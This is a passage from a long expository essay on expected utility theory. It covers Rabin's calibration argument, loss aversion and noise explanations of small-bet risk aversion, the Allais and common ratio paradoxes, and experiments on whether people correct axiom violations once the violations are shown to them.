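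James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj made this reply in 2006. According to Schechter (2006) in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, they held that Rabin had found a problem for the expected utility of wealth but not for the expected utility of income. The economist Ariel Rubinstein also argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory doesn't require the prizes to be levels of final wealth. All three are right about the axioms, which govern preferences among lotteries and leave the choice of prizes open. At any one level of wealth, an agent can satisfy all four axioms over gains and losses while refusing to risk 10 dollars to win 11 and agreeing to risk 1,500 dollars to win 150,000.

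The drawback is that the agent's choices may depend on how someone describes a bet. Khaw and colleagues recount a pair of problems that Kahneman and Tversky gave to experimental subjects in 1979. In a dollar version, the first problem gives you 1,000 dollars and then a choice between a further 500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further 1,000. The second gives you 2,000 dollars and then a choice between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In both problems, the certain option leaves you 1,500 dollars richer, and the gamble gives you an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 dollars richer. A substantial majority took the certain option in the first problem and the gamble in the second.

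No single ranking of final positions fits both answers, but a utility function over gains and losses can. However, anyone who can choose how the options are described could charge an agent with such a function a small fee to swap the gamble for the sure 1,500 dollars, and another fee to swap back. Under Broome's principle, the modeller also cannot treat the two problems as different unless the agent has a good reason to care how it reaches 1,500 dollars. Some economists therefore regard utility of income as a departure from expected utility theory, while Cox and Sadiraj count it as one version of the theory.

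Keeping final wealth and giving up the probability-weighted sum doesn't generally avoid the absurd predictions. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that don't use expected utility. This is good evidence that the sum isn't the main cause of these predictions, which no longer follow if we keep the sum and drop final wealth.

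### Why people refuse small bets

The best-known explanation, which Rabin and Richard Thaler proposed in 2001, is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose an agent counts every dollar lost as two. It refuses the bet to lose 10 dollars or gain 11, because the loss counts as 20. It accepts a bet to lose 1,500 dollars or gain 150,000, because the loss counts as only 3,000. Loss aversion therefore fits both choices, which a concave utility function of wealth could not reconcile.

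Loss aversion only has this effect if the agent judges each bet in isolation, which economists call narrow bracketing. Over 1,000 tosses of the 10-or-11 bet, an agent would gain 500 dollars on average and lose money overall only about 7% of the time. An agent that counted losses double would refuse every toss if it considered them one at a time, but would accept all 1,000 as a package. Someone whose savings rise and fall by hundreds of dollars a day is in a similar position, because one more toss hardly changes the chance of ending the day with a loss. Khaw and colleagues doubt that people would knowingly want to judge bets in isolation, since it costs them money.

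They suggest that people misjudge the amounts. In their model, a person wants to maximise expected wealth but has only a noisy impression of each sum, and the noise is proportional to the size of the sum, as it is when people estimate the number of dots on a screen. The sensible response to a noisy impression is to shade it towards the amounts that one would expect to see. Estimates therefore grow more slowly than the true amounts, in proportion to the amount raised to a power β below 1. A chance *p* of winning *X* seems as good as a certain sum *C* when

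*X*/*C* = (1/*p*)^(1/β)

If β is 0.9, for instance, a 50% chance of winning must pay about 2.16 times the certain sum to be equally attractive, although twice the sum would make the expected values equal. The ratio is the same for 5 cents as for 50 dollars, so caution over small bets no longer implies extreme caution over large ones.

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University. In several hundred trials, each student chose between a guaranteed sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a larger one. How often they gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the two sums, although the pattern was somewhat different at $31.40. Students who chose more erratically were generally more averse to risk. The model predicts this because noise causes both in the model, whereas the usual models treat them as unrelated. In a replication, Garcia and colleagues (2018)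 found that people who were worse at comparing numbers of dots also made more erratic and more cautious choices about money.

None of these gambles could lose money, so loss aversion does not easily explain the students' choices unless they saw winning nothing as a loss compared with the certain sum. But the simplest version of the noise model predicts that people will accept Rabin's own bet more often than not, because if they perceive gains and losses in the same way, a gain of 11 dollars should usually seem larger than a loss of 10. To predict a refusal, Khaw and colleagues must assume that people expect gains and losses to come in different sizes, and they leave open whether this assumption is reasonable. Experiments with stakes of a few dozen dollars are also weak evidence about large bets. Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) found that people became more cautious when real prizes rose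 to hundreds of dollars, and *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) later extended the noise model to cover such effects.

These explanations differ on whether the person or the modeller is mistaken. If people misperceive the amounts, they may care only about final wealth and fail to get what they want, which is a failure of application. If losing 10 dollars really does bother them more than gaining 11 would please them, however rich they are, the modeller was wrong to measure utility over wealth. One LessWrong commenter suspected that Neville would accept the bet if it were described as leaving him with either 14,950 or 15,055 dollars. If so, his refusal would look like an error by his own standards.

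Under either explanation, anyone who refuses small favourable bets across a wide range of wealth but accepts very favourable large ones is not maximising the expectation of a single concave utility function of final wealth. Economists can still use such a function to explain why people insure their houses, where the stakes are large enough for its curvature to matter. Rabin's result also doesn't refute the axioms, since they don't specify what the prizes are, and it doesn't undermine expected utility maximisation as a standard. It gives a person who cares only about final wealth, and who trusts that the coin is fair, a reason to start accepting small favourable bets.

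## The Allais choices and whether they come from preference, noise or complexity

A modeller can avoid Rabin's argument by measuring utility over gains and losses instead of total wealth. This does not work for the choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953, because they conflict with the independence axiom whatever utilities the modeller assigns to the prizes. Researchers still disagree about why people make these choices. People may really prefer the options they take, make random errors, or find the lotteries too hard to value correctly.

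### Two pairs of choices

The standard version of Allais's problem has prizes of 1 million and 5 million dollars, twice the amounts in the version given earlier. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) discusses it together with a simpler problem that Kahneman and Tversky popularised in 1979. In each lottery, the remaining probability is the chance of winning nothing.

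| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Allais, first | 1 million dollars for certain | 10% chance of 5 million, 89% chance of 1 million |
| Allais, second | 11% chance of 1 million | 10% chance of 5 million |
| Common ratio, first | 3,000 dollars for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 |
| Common ratio, second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |

In both problems, many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier option in the second.

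As with the smaller prizes, no utility function fits both of Allais's choices. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning 1 million dollars a utility of 1 and winning 5 million a utility of *k*. Preferring the certain million requires 0.89 + 0.10*k* to be less than 1, so *k* must be below 1.1. Preferring the 10% chance of 5 million requires 0.10*k* to be more than 0.11, so *k* must be above 1.1.

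The two choices differ only in the outcome of an 89% chance that both options share. That outcome is a million dollars in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. Independence implies that this shared part does not affect which option the person prefers.

In the common ratio problem, people first choose between a sure 3,000 dollars and an 80% chance of 4,000. The problem gets its name because the second choice divides both chances by four, leaving a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Suppose the utility of 3,000 dollars is a fraction *q* of the utility of 4,000. Under expected utility, preferring the sure 3,000 requires *q* to be above 0.8. Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 requires 0.25*q* to be below 0.20, so *q* must be below 0.8, and no one can consistently hold both preferences. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices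 vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects took the sure 3,000 and 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000.

### Weighting the probabilities

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation is prospect theory. An agent in this theory still adds up weighted values, but it values gains and losses rather than wealth, and it replaces each probability with a decision weight. Echenique and Tserenjigmid use a common formula for the weight of a probability *p*:

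*w*(*p*) = *p*^σ / (*p*^σ + (1 − *p*)^σ)^(1/σ)

If σ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If σ is 0.7, which is one of the values in their simulations, the formula gives these weights:

| Probability | 1% | 20% | 25% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.038 | 0.256 | 0.293 | 0.676 | 0.948 | 1 |

Small chances count for more than their probability and large chances for less. Going from certainty to an 80% chance reduces the weight by about a third, from 1 to 0.676, while going from 25% to 20% reduces it by only 13%, from 0.293 to 0.256, although each change reduces the probability by a fifth. Suppose someone values 3,000 dollars 0.79 times as much as 4,000 dollars. This person chooses a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, because 0.79 is more than 0.676, and then chooses a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, because 0.256 is more than 0.79 × 0.293,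 or about 0.23.

The same weights can produce Allais's choices. In the version of prospect theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, raising the chance of winning at least a million dollars from 99% to 100% adds 0.052 to the weight, while raising a chance from 10% to 11% adds only 0.010. The two limits on *k*, which were both 1.1 under expected utility, become 1.06 and 1.31. Anyone with a *k* between them takes the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second.

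People also tend to pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Both patterns would be explained if people give small chances extra weight. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated these patterns.

If the weights are part of what people want, someone could make Allais's choices after careful thought and without a mistake. Expected utility theory would then be false as a description of this person, which is a failure of the concept. This would not settle whether the person's preferences are reasonable.

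### How common the pattern is

In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann re-examined 143 versions of the common ratio problem from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. They found the usual effect in 59.4% of the versions, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse effect in 10.5%. An experimenter's choice of prizes, probabilities and procedure can make the effect appear, disappear or reverse. In a 2022 review of 81 experiments on Allais's problem, the same researchers found that the results also depended on the design.

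This doesn't necessarily support expected utility theory, because people who follow prospect theory would also show the effect in only some versions. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what an imaginary person with moderately distorted probability weights would choose in 3,645 versions with prizes of up to 10 dollars. The person switched from the safer to the riskier option in only 383 of them. In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of the lottery's expected value. When the two are further apart, one option is so much better that changing the weights doesn't affect the choice. Most experimenters have used prizes in or near this range. Their results are good evidence that many people violate expected utility theory in some choices, but they don't show how often people violate it in ordinary decisions.

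Studies that fit whole models to many choices per person also have mixed results. John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) compared how well expected utility and a range of rival theories fitted the choices of 80 people. For many of these people, expected utility fitted no worse than the rivals, and Hey and Orme concluded that expected utility plus noise describes behaviour reasonably well. Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper (2010) sorted the participants in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese experiment by how they treated probabilities. Roughly 80% distorted probabilities much as prospect theory predicts, and the other 20% came close to maximising expected value. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) fitted neural networks to the choices13k data and got the best predictions when they let the treatment of amounts and probabilities vary from problem to problem, which neither expected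 utility nor standard prospect theory allows.

### Random errors

Hey and Orme's conclusion raises the possibility that people's preferences satisfy the axioms but they sometimes pick the wrong option. Suppose someone prefers the safer option in both choices of a pair, but because of errors she takes it only 80% of the time in the first and 60% of the time in the second. If the errors are independent, she will choose "safer, then riskier" 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4) and "riskier, then safer" 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6). An experimenter who tested a hundred people like her would see far more violations in Allais's direction than in the other, even though all their preferences satisfy the theory.

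She errs more in the second choice because dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, as with the 3- and 4-dollar lotteries earlier. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues cite a long line of experiments in which people make more errors when two options are closer in value. In the widely used logit model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option is proportional to its advantage in expected utility. Under this model, someone who takes the safer option 80% of the time in the first choice will take it about 59% of the time in the second.

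Errors of this kind can also produce the opposite pattern. Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe an agent for whom 10 dollars has a utility of 8 and 30 dollars has a utility of 12. A 90% chance of 30 dollars has an expected utility of 10.8, so if random errors change each option's expected utility by at most 1, the agent never takes a sure 10 dollars over it. When both chances are a quarter as large, the choice is between a 22.5% chance of 30 dollars and a 25% chance of 10 dollars. Their expected utilities are 2.7 and 2, and the agent takes the safer option about 21% of the time. Noise therefore produces Allais's pattern only if most people prefer the safer option in the first choice, and experimenters have usually set the prizes so that most people do.

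All this assumes that the errors affect the total for each lottery. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a model in which a person's utility function varies from moment to moment and the person always maximises its expectation. The share of people who take the safer option must then be the same in both common ratio choices, and any difference counts against expected utility theory. They argue that adding errors to the totals already abandons independence, because the person's momentary ranking of lotteries almost always violates it. Such errors can even make someone choose a lottery that is worse in every respect. This is a good reason not to call the momentary rankings expected utility preferences, but a weaker reason to think that people don't make such errors, since a mistaken choice is by definition one that the person's stable preferences don't support.

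Echenique and Tserenjigmid also recommend a test that works under either model. If errors are as likely to favour one option as the other, they can move the share of people who take the safer option towards a half but not past it. So if most people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, that is evidence of a real preference. They find this reversal in 41% of the 143 versions and the opposite reversal in 7%. Kahneman and Tversky's result also passes the test.

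However, random mistakes can produce the common ratio pattern in a group with mixed preferences, even if nobody's preferences violate the theory. Suppose that 70% of a group prefer the safer option in both choices and 30% prefer the riskier option in both. The 70% always take the sure 3,000 dollars in the first choice but choose at random in the second. The 30% mistakenly take the sure 3,000 a third of the time but make no mistakes in the second choice. Overall, 80% take the sure 3,000 and 65% take the 20% chance of 4,000, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment.

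*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) shows that most earlier results are consistent with some explanation of this sort. But the explanation can require strange errors. In the example, people who prefer the riskier option would have to make mistakes only in the first choice, where its advantage is four times larger. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that anyone who allows for errors this freely will almost never detect a violation of expected utility. They simulated 10,000 experiments on choosers who followed prospect theory with some noise. The permissive standard rejected expected utility in 3 of them, and the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

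### Asking for amounts instead of choices

To separate noise from preference, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 people online to state amounts of money. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, the first question would be "What sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000?" The second would be "What amount makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000?" An expected utility maximiser gives the same answer to both, because the second question only divides the probabilities by four. Someone with a real common ratio preference gives a larger answer to the second. If errors push answers up about as often as down, they shouldn't create a consistent difference between the two answers.

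McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference in the amounts people stated, although individuals varied widely. They also gave the same people ordinary pairs of choices, and showed that noise could produce the common ratio effect in people whose stated amounts revealed no such preference. If they are right, these people have the preferences that expected utility theory describes but sometimes fail to choose accordingly. This would be a failure of application, which a modeller could correct for by adding a model of errors to the theory.

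Critics doubt that stated amounts are more reliable evidence than choices. Suppose an agent with a square-root utility function is asked what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of 30 dollars, and then what amount at a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of 30 dollars. Without errors, it answers 19.20 dollars to both questions. Suppose instead that a random error adds or subtracts one unit of utility with equal probability. The agent squares utility to convert it to dollars, so its answers to the first question average 20.20 dollars. In the second question the chances are a quarter as large, so the same error distorts the answer four times as much before squaring, and the average is 35.20 dollars. In this example the bias creates a false common ratio effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that other permissible errors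 could produce almost any pair of averages.

Comparing how many people give the larger amount in each question avoids this problem, but it requires the errors to be symmetric in a fairly demanding sense. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested a consequence of symmetric noise in choices and found that it failed in 10.5% of cases in their own data, and in 23%, 39% and 43.3% in three other datasets. These figures are only indirect evidence about stated amounts, but earlier studies often found that the amounts people state for lotteries disagree with their choices between them.

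### Making the same choice eleven times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 115 students at the University of Zurich to choose between two lotteries in each of 18 pairs. Each student saw every pair 11 times, and the researchers recorded how long each choice took. Every student changed their answer at least once on the 12 pairs that tested the Allais and common ratio effects. Students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

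The method assumes that at each repetition the person feels a difference between the options equal to the true difference in utility plus an error that averages zero. It also assumes that people answer faster when the felt difference is larger. Response times help rule out the possibility that someone chooses the worse option more often because lopsided errors make it feel slightly better most of the time and much worse occasionally. If, for every cut-off time, the person has chosen the first option within that time at least as often as the second, and more often for some cut-offs, then the felt difference must favour the first option on average. Since the errors average zero, the first option must have the higher utility, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

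This condition established a preference in 89% of cases. In the three common ratio problems, only 9% to 14% of students preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, but 52% to 65% preferred it after the experimenters scaled down the probabilities. The Allais effect was smaller. The share who preferred the riskier option rose from about 35% to about 52% in two of the three problems and hardly changed in the third.

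This is the best evidence here that random error doesn't fully explain the Allais choices, because it doesn't depend on comparing different people or assuming symmetric errors. But the sample was a small group of students choosing between modest prizes. The method also treats any consistent mistake as a preference. If a student always felt that an 80% chance was smaller than it is, the errors would not average out, and repeating the choices would not reveal the mistake.

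### Outside the usual prizes and probabilities

Real violations of expected utility theory need not take the form that prospect theory predicts. In their 2026 experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues combined the two problems into three questions. In one example, a person compares:

- 27 dollars for certain with a 90% chance of 35 dollars
- 27 dollars for certain with a 90% chance of 27 dollars and a 9% chance of 35
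- a 10% chance of 27 dollars with a 9% chance of 35

Under expected utility, all three answers depend only on whether the utility of 27 dollars is more than 90% of the utility of 35 dollars. The first and third questions form a common ratio problem, and the second and third form an Allais problem. The riskier lottery in the second question is a mixture of the two options in the first, so the first two questions also show whether people like mixtures.

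McGranaghan and colleagues put 20 variations of these questions to 2,102 people. They found both usual effects near the classic probabilities. Over much of the rest of the range, the common ratio effect was modest, the Allais effect was strongly reversed, and people preferred the mixture to both the sure amount and the original lottery. Neither expected utility nor the leading versions of prospect theory can explain this combination. Results from ordinary choices agreed with the stated amounts but were noisier.

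These are averages over very different people. The most common individual combination of effects accounted for only 15% of observations, and McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in stated amounts reflects real differences in preference. They suggest that people weigh the total chance of winning something against how good the winnings would be, but they devised this explanation to fit the results, and it still needs independent tests. Their evidence counts against expected utility as an exact description and against the assumption that everyone departs from it in the same way.

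### Lotteries without the risk

People may also misjudge lotteries because lotteries are complicated. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* by asking people to value sure payments broken into parts to look like lotteries. For a 10% chance of 25 dollars, the riskless "mirror" is a sure payment of 10% of 25 dollars, or 2.50 dollars. Because the payment is sure, a person's attitude to risk can't affect its value.

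Oprea nevertheless found much the same patterns for mirrors as for lotteries, often equally strong. People valued the mirrors as if distorting probabilities, although the mirrors involved none, and seemed averse to losses where they couldn't lose anything. Those who showed the patterns more strongly for mirrors also tended to show them more strongly for lotteries. He concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes that complexity causes. This bears on Allais's choices indirectly, through the probability weights that prospect theory uses to explain them. If the weights come from the difficulty of valuing a lottery, and not from what people want, then the fault lies in how people compare lotteries. This is again a failure of application, but a consistent one, so averaging over many choices would not remove it.

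Banki and colleagues (2025) re-analysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and argue that most participants didn't understand the task. Three-quarters of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. Those who did were also 5 to 10 times as likely as participants in earlier studies to choose an option that was worse in every respect.

Confusion could create the patterns without any distorted weights. Suppose someone picks a random amount between 0 and 25 dollars for every question. Their average answer will be 12.50, which is far too high for 10% of 25 dollars and far too low for 90% of it. This person will seem to give too much weight to small percentages and too little to large ones. They will answer lottery questions the same way, so the two sets of answers will also be correlated. Banki and colleagues found that participants who probably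 understood the task valued the mirrors at their expected value, but valued the lotteries in line with prospect theory.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that difficulty with arithmetic alone causes the patterns, since these people could evidently do the multiplication. But they were only a quarter of the sample and may have been unusually careful or numerate. A lottery may also be hard to value in ways that a mirror is not. Someone who understands a mirror can find its value with a single multiplication, but no such calculation tells people how much a chance of 25 dollars is worth to them.

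In his response, Oprea says that some of the criticisms refute claims that he didn't make and that his empirical argument doesn't depend on. In a shorter reply to Data Colada, he also denies that he rejected prospect theory and proposed to replace it with complexity. He calls prospect theory a descriptive theory and says that researchers have long been unsure exactly what it describes.

An economist who accepts the as-if reading can largely ignore this uncertainty. If people consistently choose as though they gave a 1% chance too much weight, expected utility predicts their choices badly whether the weight is a taste or a mistake. The distinction matters for working out what people would choose if they fully understood their options. Someone who values a guaranteed payment of 10% of 25 dollars at 5 dollars has made an arithmetic error, and will probably correct it after seeing the multiplication.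 Someone who takes the certain million and then the 10% chance of 5 million has made no such error, and may or may not want to change either choice after seeing that they conflict.

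## Whether people correct their violations when shown them

At a symposium in Paris in May 1952, Allais put his two choices to Leonard Savage as hypothetical questions. Savage took the certain prize in the first and the riskier lottery in the second, which violated the sure-thing principle of his own theory. He later pictured each choice as a draw from 100 numbered tickets and set aside the 89 on which both options pay the same. On the other 11, he preferred the sure prize. He therefore reversed his second answer, and wrote in his 1954 book that he had "corrected an error".

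Savage granted that preferences are subjective and so can't be errors in one sense, but he thought they could be in a subtler sense. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, define this subtler sense in a way experimenters can use. A violation of an axiom is a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the axiom and their own choices. The mistake can have any source, including a random slip or a consistent misjudgement. Savage's second answer was a mistake by this definition.

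In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed embarrassment as a test of rationality. In his view, a violation is irrational if the person is embarrassed by it once someone explains it, and rational otherwise. The same pair of choices could therefore be irrational for Savage and rational for Allais. Gilboa also thought that when people violate the axioms, theorists can either change the theory to fit people or "preach" the theory and hope that people will change.

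The test is hard to run. People may keep a violation because the experimenter explained the axiom too little for them to understand it, or give in to a forceful explanation because they think the experimenter wants them to (a demand effect). Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) argue in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that researchers can reduce one of these risks only by increasing the other.

### The first experiments

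Kenneth MacCrimmon pioneered this research in 1968. He had business executives make a set of choices and read arguments for and against five postulates of decision theory, and then discussed the postulates with them for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the postulates either at first or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that the discussion had pushed the executives to agree with the postulates.

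In a 1974 experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with hypothetical prizes. Each person answered, read a written argument for the opposite answer and chose again, with no discussion. Most people violated the theory, and few changed their choices. In a second experiment, people read the arguments on both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the independence axiom as more convincing, yet most of them obeyed it in Allais's problem. In the same year, Moskowitz let students' course grades depend on their choices and gave them one argument for each side. The students' choices moved only slightly towards expected utility.

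MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) asked people to rate 20 rules, some from decision theory and others based on common reasons for departing from it. People typically rated the second kind higher, but their choices often contradicted their ratings. It is therefore risky to infer the principles people accept from their choices, or their choices from the principles they accept.

### Accepting a rule and breaking it

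Nielsen and Rehbeck asked about both. They had 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, say which rules they wanted to follow. The subjects then made choices that might break those rules, and finally saw any conflicts and had a chance to resolve them. A random draw determined which answer they were paid for, so an answer at any stage could affect their earnings. Two of the rules were transitivity and independence, and the other four were:

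- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: a person who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are available.
- Dominance: if A gives at least as high a chance as B of winning more than any given amount, the person picks A.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing it in both with some other shared part doesn't change which one the person picks. Allais's choices violate this rule directly.
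- Consistency: a person who picks A over B once always picks A over B.

In the first stage, subjects saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them. For example, if someone accepted transitivity and then picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C. Anyone who rejected the rule would make that last choice themselves. Accepting a rule is a fairly strong sign of approval, because people generally dislike handing over their choices. Rejecting one is a weaker sign of disapproval, since someone who agrees with a rule may expect to follow it without help.

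Some people might accept any rule that an experimenter offers. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave each axiom an opposite, which they call a control axiom. Under the control for transitivity, a person who prefers A to B and B to C should pick C over A. On average, about 85% of subjects accepted an axiom and about 10% accepted a control.

In the second stage, subjects chose between lotteries that had produced many violations in earlier studies. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% violated it at least once, and 85% of those who had accepted dominance violated that axiom at least once. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had rejected it, a difference that could be due to chance. This weakens Friedman and Savage's argument from the appeal of the axioms, because subjects who accepted an axiom were no more likely to follow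 it.

In the third stage, each subject saw a rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it, with a note explaining that the rule implied different choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
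| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six controls | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choices, or made new choices that still broke the rule.

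Overall, subjects most often reacted as Savage did. When they resolved a conflict by either changing their choices or giving up the rule, but not both, they changed their choices 79% of the time for axioms but only 36% of the time for control rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, but they warn against assuming this of violations in general.

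The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Tiredness may explain some of them. In another version of the experiment, subjects paid a dollar to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to the rule, and more of them accepted rules and so faced conflicts. They left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. But a person can also value a rule in general and want an exception to it. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued in 2009 that such conflicts are natural, and that people may resolve some in favour of the rule and others in favour of the particular choice.

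### Independence on its own

The result for independence, the axiom that Allais's choices call into question, is much weaker than the overall figure. Subjects corrected 34% of their violations of independence and left almost half unchanged. They also changed their choices to fit the control for independence 24% of the time, and with only 29 control cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

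Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence online with 500 people. This time participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite, which served as the control. If people are just as willing to correct their choices to fit a senseless rule, their corrections are poor evidence that they respect independence. The comparison is imperfect because three times as many people accepted independence as accepted the control, and those who accepted the control tended to understand the task less well.

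Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory results one axiom at a time, giving less weight to people who committed many violations. Subjects corrected their choices reliably more often for the axiom than for its control in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For some other axioms, there was too little evidence to tell. For instance, subjects corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but the few who had accepted its control violated that control only seven times in all, so the lack of a reliable difference does not show that people reject consistency.

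Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control rule. The difference was statistically reliable, but the same measure gave about 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. Of the new participants, 51% accepted the control rule, which tells someone who picks A from three lotteries to pick B over A once the third is gone. It is hard to believe that half of them wanted to choose this way, so many probably didn't understand the rules they were accepting.

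### Arguments about a particular choice

A rule about coloured circles may appeal to people because it doesn't remind them of cases in which they would want to break it. Slovic and Tversky's method avoids this by giving people an argument about a choice they have just made. Humphrey and Kruse repeated their test in 2024 with 147 people at the University of Osnabrück, this time with real payments. People who had violated the sure-thing principle in an Allais problem read Savage's case for obeying it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's case for violating it. Everyone then chose again.

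| First choices | Obeyed after the argument | Violated after the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
| Violated (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

About 41% of people violated the principle both before and after the arguments, but the direction of the violations changed. At first, violations in Allais's direction (safer, then riskier) were about as common as the reverse. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and 11 made the reverse ones. Humphrey and Kruse conclude, as Allais did, that violating the principle can be reasonable.

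The individual changes support a more cautious conclusion. More than half of the people who read Savage's argument then obeyed the principle. Of the 50 who ended with Allais's choices, 31 had obeyed the principle until they read Allais's argument, and only 17 had made his choices both times. Few people ended with the reverse pattern, which is unsurprising because nobody read an argument for it. Some people would have switched without reading anything, as students did when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had them choose again.

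Still, the experiment reveals a problem for Gilboa's test. If Savage's argument can persuade some people to stop violating the principle, and Allais's can persuade others to stop obeying it, then whether a person counts as irrational may depend on which argument they hear.

### Who counts as rejecting an axiom

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had accepted an axiom and then broken it. This left out everyone who had rejected the axiom at the start, the people most likely to break it on purpose. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, let everyone revise. They also dropped the absurd control axioms, in case these had made the real ones look better, and called the axioms "choice assistants". When revising, subjects saw all their choices relating to an axiom together, so that they could judge it by its effects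 on several choices.

Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries for which people might have a reason to break the rules. In one problem, a random number determines which of four columns applies, and the lotteries pay these amounts in euros:

| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying 30 euros, but the first has a 42% chance of paying 9 and the second only 38%. Dominance therefore requires people to pick the first. But in the last column the first lottery pays nothing and the second pays 30, so a person who wants to avoid regretting their choice might pick the second and stand by it.

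With these changes, the 237 subjects in Bonn accepted only 61% of the axioms on average. Acceptance ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Only a quarter of the cases, each being one person's responses on one axiom, fitted either description. In most of the others, the person hadn't broken the axiom at all. Of the cases that did fit, about 70% were intentional. The share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency (here, treating lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities alike) and 91% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues did not test the independence axiom itself.

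The choice of whom to count explains much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had rejected an axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. It fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 91% to 63% for branch independence.

But including these people creates a bias in the other direction. Someone who turns an axiom down, breaks it and then changes nothing counts as having violated it intentionally, whereas a violation counts as a mistake only if the person later changes a choice. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person had turned the axiom down from the start and never reconsidered. Some of these people surely rejected the axiom, but others may only have wanted to make their own choices, or may not have bothered to revise them.

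Herweg and colleagues also showed the same problems to 112 other people, with each lottery as a plain list of prizes and probabilities. Nobody in this group violated dominance, although 52% of the main group had done so at least once. The list makes it easy to see which lottery is better and also hides the possible regret, so either change could explain the result. For the other three axioms, the share of violations that were intentional stayed between 71% and 87%.

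### Independence in small steps

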